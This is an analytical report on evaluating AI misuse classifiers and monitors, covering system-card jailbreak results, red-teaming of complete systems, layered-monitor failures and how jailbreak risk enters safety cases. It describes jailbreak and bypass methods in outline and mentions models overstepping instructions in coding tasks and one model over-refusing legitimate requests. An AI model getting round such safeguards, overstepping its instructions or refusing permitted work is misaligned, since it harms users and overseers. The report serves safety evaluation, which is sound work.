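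### OpenAI's tests of Astra without its classifiers

A system card is a developer's description of a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains material for several parts of this form, but much of it concerns the generator.

OpenAI built one set of tests from difficult conversations based on real use. It focused on cases that its existing models handled poorly, because those models were already scoring close to the maximum on an easier set. OpenAI warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic", so they don't belong in the block for ordinary output. Choosing cases that older models failed can also make a newer model look better than it is, because the set may not include the newer model's own typical mistakes.

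For its fixed attack set, OpenAI had attacker models write prompts designed to jailbreak GPT models. The table shows the share of these attacks that each model refused, with 95% intervals.

| Category | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% (3.6% to 8.1%) | 97.3% (95.6% to 98.7%) |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% (7.4% to 13.5%) | 98.2% (96.8% to 99.5%) |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% (17.6% to 25.7%) | 94.7% (92.5% to 96.8%) |
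| Violence, severe | 48.3% (43.2% to 53.3%) | 98.3% (96.9% to 99.5%) |
| Cyber | 59.0% (53.9% to 64.1%) | 91.5% (88.4% to 94.4%) |

OpenAI explains that the older models score low because the prompts were meant to defeat them. In the injury study, snippets collected against one classifier similarly made that classifier look worst. The jump from 5.8% to 97.3% therefore reflects both a real improvement and the way the attackers produced the prompts. The intervals cover only the random variation from drawing a few hundred prompts from these attackers, not how the results might change with a different attacker.

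To test whether Astra's training carried over to a new attacker, OpenAI took half the prompts in each category from a held-out attacker, one that had supplied no training data. The published figures combine the two halves. Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the cyber attacks. If every failure came from the held-out attacker, the failure rate on that half would be 17%. Reporting the halves separately would show whether the training carried over.

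Other attackers in OpenAI's tests could adapt to the model's answers over several messages. OpenAI plots the model's success rate against the attacker's budget of *n* attempts, counting a success only if the model avoids unsafe help in all *n*. The success rate is one minus the failure rate under attack, so the plot gives the curve that the attack block needs, with effort measured in attempts. Astra again did better than earlier models, and these attackers were quite different from those used in training, so this result is stronger evidence of improvement than the result on the fixed set.

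The smaller GPT-6 Luna also improved on these tests, but OpenAI cautions that some of its higher scores may reflect a tendency to refuse more requests in general, including legitimate ones. A report therefore needs to show the false-positive rate on ordinary output next to the attack result.

OpenAI uses two different units in its tests of prompt injection. On its own automated attacks, Astra resisted 99.79% of queries on average, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. If every query independently had a 0.21% chance of failure, an attacker with 100 queries would succeed at least once 19% of the time. The security company Gray Swan instead estimated the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts at a scenario, which was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan's figure is easier to interpret because it includes the number of attempts.

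In the jailbreak tests and the tests on difficult conversations, OpenAI switched off the classifiers that protect the model in production. The results show how often the generator refuses, so they can't be used to report the classifier's miss rate on ordinary output or its failure rate under attack. They also probably overstate how easily an attacker could get harmful help from the deployed product.

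### Attacks on the complete system

OpenAI also tested Astra with its safeguards on. Four private red-teaming organisations attacked it through an interface that showed them which stage of the safeguards had blocked a message. OpenAI judged each jailbreak by how much prohibited behaviour it allowed and how much it weakened the model's abilities. None of the organisations found a jailbreak that met the criteria.

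That account covers attackers, access and the success criterion, but not the number of hours. OpenAI does give a budget for part of its own automated search, about 200,000 hours on the equivalent of an Nvidia A100 chip, which counts only the computation for running the model under attack. In its searches for new techniques, OpenAI found additional jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws. It says it put mitigations in place for these jailbreaks.

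Results from before and after a fix need separate entries. The GPT-5.6 system card describes the best universal jailbreak that OpenAI's automated search found. With blocking off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks, almost the same as its normal 83.6%. With the safeguards on, it completed 10.0%, and 0% after OpenAI added further mitigations. The 0% belongs on the fixed-set line, because by then OpenAI knew about the attack and had worked to stop it.

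AISI's testing of the same model shows why the distinction matters. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours, even though OpenAI kept improving the system in response. AISI had unusually good access, including to the reasoning of the model used to determine what to block. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks before launch, but AISI expected more testing to find similar ones.

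For Astra, an outside test by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio comes closest to measuring both missed harm and false alarms. With safeguards on, Astra failed to refuse 17.1% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, down from 33.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. SecureBio chose the requests, so neither figure estimates a rate on ordinary traffic. The test also counts refusals by the model and blocks by the classifiers together.

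### What the recall figures describe

OpenAI calls the classifiers that screen for dangerous biology and cybersecurity content misuse monitors. A fast model picks out conversations on those subjects, and a slower one decides whether to block. To test this system, OpenAI combined three sources:

- borderline or plausibly high-risk cases based on production traffic
- conversations from its investigations team that it wants the monitors to catch
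- synthetic examples of behaviour it hadn't seen in production

OpenAI used the same description for the test set in its GPT-5.6 card. There, OpenAI reports recall, the share of harmful items the monitors catch:

| Part flagged | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Generated answer | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

GPT-5.6's monitors missed 5.2% of the biology cases and 19.4% of the cybersecurity cases. Neither figure is a miss rate on ordinary output, because OpenAI chose the shares of borderline, investigated and synthetic cases, and a different mix would give different figures for the same monitors.

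The measured miss rates could be higher or lower than the rates on ordinary output. OpenAI made the set difficult, which would raise them. But if earlier monitors helped the investigations team find its conversations, the set leaves out some of the harm that monitors tend to miss, which would lower them.

The figures also suggest that checking both the prompt and the answer helps less than it would if misses on the two were independent. Suppose "overall" means that the monitors flagged the prompt, the answer or both. With independent misses, they would miss both in about 1.3% of biology cases and 5.1% of cybersecurity cases. They actually missed both in 5.2% and 19.4%, so a case that gets past one check would be much more likely than average to get past the other.

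In the same card, OpenAI reports 93.5% recall on key prompts from red-teamers attempting six practice tasks related to biological threats. This is a share of prompts, so it doesn't show how many of the red-teamers completed a task, which the attack block would need.

The Astra card does include a large sample of realistic use, but for a different monitor, which looks for the model overstepping its instructions. OpenAI reran 54,218 past coding tasks from its own employees. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.135%). Both figures exclude any misbehaviour the monitor missed.

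### Anthropic's classifier paper

The *Constitutional Classifiers++* paper separately reports its flag rate, its results on stored jailbreaks and its red-teaming results, much as the form does. For the stored jailbreaks, Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was never used to train the classifiers. The best version of their activation probe let about 1.4% of these attacks succeed.

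The flag rate of 0.05% comes from traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. Almost all of this traffic was presumably harmless, so the false-positive rate was at most about 0.05%, even if every flag was a mistake. The classifier ran as a shadow deployment, meaning that it scored real traffic without acting on it. This setup also suits measuring the miss rate, because the generator finishes its answers whether or not the classifier would have blocked them. The remaining step in measuring the miss rate would be to label a random sample of the traffic.

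The main text of the paper gives neither the prevalence nor the number of harmful conversations in ordinary traffic, so a reader can't calculate a miss rate. The stored jailbreaks can't substitute for this traffic, and neither can the classifiers' training data, which is synthetic. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data closer to production traffic could improve the classifiers.

### Possible reasons for the missing miss rate

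Neither OpenAI's evaluation of its misuse monitors nor the main text of the Anthropic paper gives a miss rate on a random sample of naturally occurring harmful traffic. The companies' descriptions of their systems suggest several possible reasons.

Measuring the miss rate on ordinary output is expensive when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 asks for serious help with a chemical weapon. Labelling a million conversations would turn up about ten, and if the classifier caught all ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. The labels would also be expensive because telling dangerous chemistry from ordinary chemistry takes expertise. OpenAI had specialists in biology and cybersecurity check the examples in its test set.

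Privacy is another obstacle, because someone would have to read a random sample made up mostly of harmless private conversations. OpenAI also promises some customers that it won't retain their data. It says that, because of its privacy commitments, it can't always explain in detail why its misalignment monitor stopped a conversation.

Companies may also think that the number would help attackers or that it poorly measures the danger they care about most. OpenAI's public account of its safeguards omits details that attackers could use. The company also worries less about a single answer getting past one layer, because it expects someone planning a biological attack to need repeated, tailored help. For that threat, a test with persistent attackers is more informative than a count of isolated misses.

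These reasons are strongest for weapons. Conversations about self-harm or violence are probably much more common, so a company could find enough of them to estimate a useful miss rate. Secrecy is also a better reason to withhold a breakdown by topic, which could show attackers where to concentrate, than to withhold one overall rate. Even where harmful conversations are rare, a company could report how many it labelled and how many of those its classifier missed, with a wide interval to reflect the uncertainty.

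### The MLCommons gap

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, publishes scores with and without attacks side by side. Its AILuminate Jailbreak benchmark starts with a baseline of 1,200 text prompts covering twelve categories of harm. MLCommons intends this baseline to represent a naive user who isn't trying to defeat the system. The benchmark then applies publicly known jailbreaks and grades the answers by the same rules. MLCommons reports the difference between the two results, called the Resilience Gap, for each category of harm and overall. None of the 39 models it tested scored the same with and without attacks.

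Using the same grading rules for both results removes one common source of false differences. But the baseline prompts were written to cover chosen categories of harm, not sampled from traffic, so the baseline doesn't estimate the miss rate on ordinary output. The attacks are already public, so the score under attack has the limits of any fixed attack set. Both scores also describe a whole AI system, so they don't show how much a separate classifier contributed.

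Subtracting one score from the other also loses information. A system that gives safe answers 99% of the time without attacks and 89% with them has a gap of ten points, and so does one that falls from 60% to 50%. But attacks make failures 11 times as common in the first system and only 1.25 times as common in the second. A system that already fails on nearly every baseline prompt will have a tiny gap because its score can barely fall further, and a system that refuses everything will have no gap at all. The gap is therefore useful only alongside both original scores and the false-positive rate.

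The invented classifier in the form has a miss rate 2.9 percentage points higher on stored attacks than on ordinary output. Yet eight of the twelve testers beat it within 40 hours.

FAR.AI includes the attacker's effort in its results by estimating what an attack costs. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, for example, estimates that a reliable jailbreak of Grok 4.5 costs $24 in the model's weakest subject area. This figure belongs only in the attack block because it doesn't measure how often the same safeguards miss harm in ordinary use.

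## What each result says about deployment risk

The ordinary miss rate and the failure rate under attack belong in separate parts of a company's estimate of how much harm its product is likely to do. Harm from ordinary misses grows with traffic, while harm from attacks depends on how many people try to defeat the classifier and how widely others use an attack that works.

### A risk estimate in two parts

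Over a given period, the expected harm is the sum of two products:

- ordinary harm = outputs × prevalence × ordinary miss rate × harm per miss
- attack harm = attackers × chance that each succeeds before the company stops them × successful uses of each working attack before a fix × harm per use

In the attack formula, every attacker's success adds harm. But once somebody has published a universal jailbreak, a second one adds much less. For shared attacks, the chance that at least one attacker succeeds can therefore replace the first two factors.

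Suppose a chatbot writes 10 million answers a day, 1 in 10,000 of them harmful, and its classifier has an ordinary miss rate of 0.1%. The chatbot writes 1,000 harmful answers a day, and the classifier misses about one of them. Suppose also that 20 people try to break the classifier during the year, each with an independent 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If someone who succeeds shares the attack, and others use it 500 times a day with 90% success, the classifier misses another 450 harmful answers a day.

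| | Harmful answers a day | Misses a day | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary output | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Shared attack | 500 | 450 | 90% |
| All traffic | 1,500 | 451 | 30% |

The ordinary miss rate is still 0.1%, and a company that removed attacks from its samples would go on reporting that figure.

Ordinary use produces 365 misses a year. If the company needs 30 days to fix the shared attack, that attack produces 13,500 misses. Assuming at most one shared attack a year and a 12% chance that nobody finds one, the expected number of misses from shared attacks is about 11,900 a year. Halving the ordinary miss rate would prevent about 180 misses a year, while halving the time needed to fix the attack would prevent about 5,900.

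The 88% depends on treating the attackers as independent and equally able. If two of the 20 attackers are certain to succeed and the rest have no chance, the average is still 10%, but the chance that someone breaks the classifier is 100%. The 10% might instead reflect the company's uncertainty about whether the classifier has a weakness that all of the attackers would find. In that case they all succeed or all fail, and the chance of at least one success is only 10%.

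Harm per use is the hardest factor to estimate. AISI cautions that a model's compliance with harmful requests may not indicate risk, because the information could be inaccurate or a novice might be unable to use it. But in AISI's own tests, the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol were 4.7 times as high for non-experts using frontier models as for those using only the internet. For example, if 10% of the internet-only group had succeeded, about 34% would have succeeded with a model. Further steps remain between a feasible protocol and actual harm.

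### Which result should guide which decision

The ordinary miss rate is the main guide to accidental harm to many users, such as when a chatbot gives dangerous advice about medicines to someone who asked an innocent question. The number of such answers rises in proportion to traffic, so the company can estimate how many incidents to expect if it doubles its user base, or how many a stricter threshold would prevent.

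A low ordinary miss rate gives real assurance about ordinary use, provided that the sample resembles the traffic and no single miss would be catastrophic. It also gives some assurance about careless misuse. The ordinary miss rate applies to a person who asks plainly for something harmful and gives up after one refusal, because that person isn't searching for the classifier's mistakes.

The ordinary miss rate gives almost no assurance about a few people who keep trying to get past the classifier. In the example, even if the classifier missed nothing in ordinary output, daily misses would fall only from 451 to 450. When that kind of misuse is the concern, the decision to release a product should be based on the attack result and an estimate of how far a working attack would spread. The ordinary miss rate also loses its value once the company has trained the generator against the classifier.

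Some harms can result from a single successful attack, so the relevant figure is the chance that anyone succeeds, and a quick fix can't undo the damage. To keep that chance below 1% with 20 independent attackers, each attacker's chance of success would have to be about 0.05% or less. By the rule of three, a company would need about 6,000 comparable testers, all unsuccessful, to establish a figure that low. Red-teaming on any realistic scale can't do this, so the company needs some other protection, such as restricting who can use the capability or removing it from the generator.

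One harmful answer is rarely enough for an attacker to succeed. Someone planning a biological attack would probably need many accurate answers over weeks, which gives the company more chances to intervene. Accidents, however, may involve no attacker and take only one failure. If one wrong action by an AI agent could destroy a hospital's records, the company needs a forecast of rare failures in ordinary use rather than an attack test.

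### Bans, monitoring and fixes

Account bans lower the chance that each attacker succeeds. Suppose every attempt has a 0.1% chance of working, and the company closes an account after ten blocked attempts. An attacker with one account has about a 1% chance, and 20 such attackers have an 18% chance of at least one success. If each attacker can open ten accounts, that chance rises to 86%. Most of the protection comes from the difficulty of getting another account, which a test of the classifier doesn't measure.

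A company can also treat risky accounts more strictly without closing them. OpenAI has Astra refuse a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk, and its monitoring of those accounts covers more context. The broader monitoring could catch someone who spreads a harmful project over several conversations that each look harmless alone.

Monitoring after the event shortens the time an attack stays usable, but it works much better on shared attacks than on private ones. If reviewers have a 1% chance of noticing each successful use, they have a 99% chance of noticing an attack that succeeds 450 times in a day. If one person uses an attack successfully once a week, the chance of noticing it over a year is only about 41%, and that person may be the user with the most serious plans.

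Monitoring depends on having records to search. Anthropic's June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the company keeps Fable 5 customer data for 30 days to research and mitigate jailbreaks, although this somewhat hurts its relations with customers. If an attack were used once a week, these records would contain about four uses at any time.

Once a company knows about an attack, it has to decide how urgently to respond. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that adds up scores on four questions:

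- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how much effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could obtain it

The answers to the first two questions affect the harm per use, and the other two affect how many people will use the attack and how soon. Anthropic illustrates the scale with a hypothetical jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw disclosed in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe then, assuming no other tool could find the flaw. Today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

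Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. By 12 June the US government knew of a report in which Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards, and it imposed export controls on the model. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. It restored access on 1 July, after the government had lifted the controls. The 19 days from 12 June to 1 July include government decisions as well as engineering, so they don't measure how fast a company can fix a classifier.

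According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. The company says the technique exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. In the invented example, if a fix blocked 99% of uses of the shared attack, the 450 daily misses would fall to 4.5, which is still more than the one daily miss on ordinary output. If the same fix raised the false-positive rate by 0.05 percentage points, it would block about 5,000 more harmless answers a day.

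Patching only the reported version of an attack may also leave other variants working on some prompts. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) examined variants within two families of attack and found that the most successful variant failed on some prompts where others succeeded. The risk estimate should therefore count the time to a fix until the whole family stops working, which can be much later than the first patch.

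### Layers that miss the same things

Companies often add further layers, such as a second classifier or a monitor that reads the generator's reasoning. If two layers each miss 1% of harmful answers, it is tempting to multiply the rates and claim a combined miss rate of 0.01%. The correct calculation is:

- combined miss rate = miss rate of layer A × share of A's misses that layer B also misses

The share of A's misses that B also misses equals B's overall miss rate only if the layers fail independently. If B misses everything that A misses, the combined rate is 1%, a hundred times the product of the two miss rates. Even a moderate correlation of 0.3 between the two layers' misses gives a combined rate of about 0.3%, or 30 times the product.

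Detectors from different companies can still miss many of the same attacks. The three that Biswas tested came from two vendors, yet all of them missed most of the task-changing instructions. In a controlled experiment, he found that this was because they responded to harmful wording and hardly at all to the fact that somebody had hidden an instruction in a document. A general-purpose language model used as a judge had the same weakness. The three detectors missed 69%, 69% and 97% of these attacks, so if their misses were independent, 46% would get past all three. Those rates alone are consistent with any share from 35% to 69%, and a shared cause makes the upper end of that range more likely.

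Layers help more when they examine different things. Anthropic reports that the activation probe in its newest system catches some things that the external classifier misses, and vice versa. An account ban depends on a person's behaviour over time, so it can work even when every classifier misses the same attack, as long as the attacker triggers some of them while searching for it. A ban does not stop someone who already has a working attack.

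Tests on ordinary output don't show how often an attack that gets past one layer will also get past another. Two classifiers may happen to miss different ordinary answers, but an attacker will look for answers that both miss. The number of tries this takes depends partly on the system's feedback. If two layers each pass one in 100 of the attacker's variations, independently, an attacker who learns only whether a message got through needs about 10,000 tries on average. If the system reveals which layer blocked the message, and the attacker can solve each layer separately, about 200 tries are enough. A company should therefore attack the complete system, with the feedback that real users would get, and measure the combined failure rate.

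### Turning red-teaming hours into risk

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers state what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they have in mind, list the safeguards, gather evidence that these work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. It also suggests bringing in third parties to collect or check the evidence.

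These steps don't convert a red-teaming result into an amount of risk. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a hypothetical developer could do so. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs concerns novices, whom they define as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer proceeds as follows:

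1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that such a person would make.
2. Red-teamers try to get the requests answered. The developer plots each tester's hours against the number of requests answered, giving partial credit for answers less helpful than those of an unguarded model.
3. The developer adds time for safeguards that it tests separately and extends the curves to longer periods.
4. An "uplift model" turns the curves into expected harm per year and subtracts the harm expected with no AI assistant.
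5. The developer releases the assistant only if the result is below a set threshold, keeps testing after release, and acts before the estimate rises above the threshold.

Account bans are one safeguard to test separately, because constant bans would leave testers little time to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds a time penalty. Another team sets the size of the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get around the identity checks. Experts then adjust it for illegal methods that testers can't use.

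The uplift model rests on two relations. Let *a* be the number of attempts a year, *D* the damage from a successful one, and *p*(*t*) the chance that an attempt lasting time *t* succeeds:

- risk = *a* × *D* × average of *p*(*t*) over the lengths of time people are willing to spend

Safeguards make everything take longer. If a novice would put *Q* requests a day to an unguarded assistant, and evading the safeguards for *r* requests takes *E*(*r*) days, then:

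- *p* with safeguards at time (*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p* without safeguards at time *r*/*Q*

(For the risk with no assistant, the printed formula uses the success curve of the unguarded assistant. By the paper's own definitions this must be a slip.)

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the shape of *E* matters. Suppose ten people a year make an attempt. Each needs answers to 100 requests at five a day, and anyone who gets them all has a 10% chance of success. They differ in how long they will persist.

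| Situation | Days needed | People who persist that long | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 20 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Two days to get past the safeguards for each request | 220 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Ten days to find a universal jailbreak, then no further delay | 30 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Universal jailbreak already public | 20 | 6 | 0.6 |

The system that takes ten days to break carries ten times the risk of the one that takes two, even though it looks five times as strong by time to first failure. This is because a single jailbreak gets it to answer all 100 requests. Once that jailbreak is public, the safeguards provide no protection until the developer fixes the flaw.

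Clymer and colleagues simulate this worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly appears. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold because each attempt takes a long time. They conclude that a developer who promises to respond within one month would be quick enough. The one-month limit is arbitrary, and they acknowledge that it would be far too long if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm in a few days. They consider this kind of argument difficult to make for such fast threats and for harms that need only a few requests.

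The simulation also assumes that releasing the jailbreak doesn't change how many people make attempts, which seems optimistic. A widely reported jailbreak could attract people who would never have looked for one, and the risk would then rise faster than the simulation predicts.

### From paid testers to real attackers

The argument depends on the claim that the average red-teamer is more competent than the average novice, with comparable resources and good incentives. This is probably the argument's weakest step, because almost all the evidence for it comes from how the developer recruits, pays and equips the testers. Clymer and colleagues have the developer hire people with a record of evading safeguards, pay them well for success, drop those who do much worse than the rest, and exclude anyone who owns shares in the company. Testers also have an advantage over real novices because they may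 take the requests in any order and they see a score for each answer.

The claim is plausible for lone novices. The AISI test that took more than seven hours used experts, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack, but it gives no measurement of this. A developer could check by giving novices the same harmless stand-in requests, access and time as the experts.

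Even if every tester is more skilled than every attacker, there may be enough attackers that one finds a jailbreak the testers missed. Suppose each of ten testers has a 2% chance of finding a universal jailbreak. The chance that none of them finds one is 82%. After release, 1,000 people try, each with a tenth of a tester's chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is 86%. If that person shares the jailbreak, others need little skill to use it. The person who finds it may not want to cause harm and may publish it out of curiosity or for prestige.

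Clymer and colleagues recognise this danger. In their safety case, the developer keeps red-teaming after release, and the testers may search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on black markets. The safety case must then show that the testers learn of a shared attack about as soon as the people who would misuse it, rather than that they are better than everyone else at inventing attacks. Skill at breaking classifiers is poor evidence of how soon the testers learn of shared attacks, but the developer could measure this by recording how long past jailbreaks had circulated before its team found them.

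The restriction to novices leaves out better-funded groups. Even a novice's $30,000 budget could be enough to defeat safeguards with the top rating from Timm and colleagues, who rate safeguards as strong if finding a universal jailbreak with their tools would cost more than $5,000. The highest rewards in the Anthropic programmes that Cunningham and colleagues describe were between $25,000 and $35,000. Those sums may attract many capable people, but a criminal group or a government could value a working attack far more highly and pay a full-time team to find it.

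*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends giving testers advantages that real attackers lack, because a bad actor might put in much more effort than the testers do. Nobody has established how large an advantage would make up for a given difference in effort, and the same paper says that relating the difficulty of a jailbreak to overall risk needs more research. Paid participants can also do worse than other attackers, as they did with Anthropic's two-stage system.

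Real attackers can also switch to a different model, which testers of one system can't do. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every area tested, and points out that someone refused by one model will probably try others. A strong classifier may therefore mostly send attackers to other models. The uplift model can account for this by assuming that attackers without the new assistant could still use those models. That lowers the estimate of the new assistant's added risk, but the total risk from all the models remains, and every developer could use the same reasoning to excuse its own weak safeguards.

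A developer can check how much its conclusion depends on the testers by recalculating with different assumptions about attackers. With 20 independent attackers, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18% if each has a 1% chance, 88% at 10%, and more than 99% at 30%. With 200 attackers at 1% each, it is 87%. Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters and advise caution if a safety case is very sensitive to the model's details. If a release would be acceptable at 18% but not at 88%, the developer needs better evidence about who will attack before relying on the estimate.
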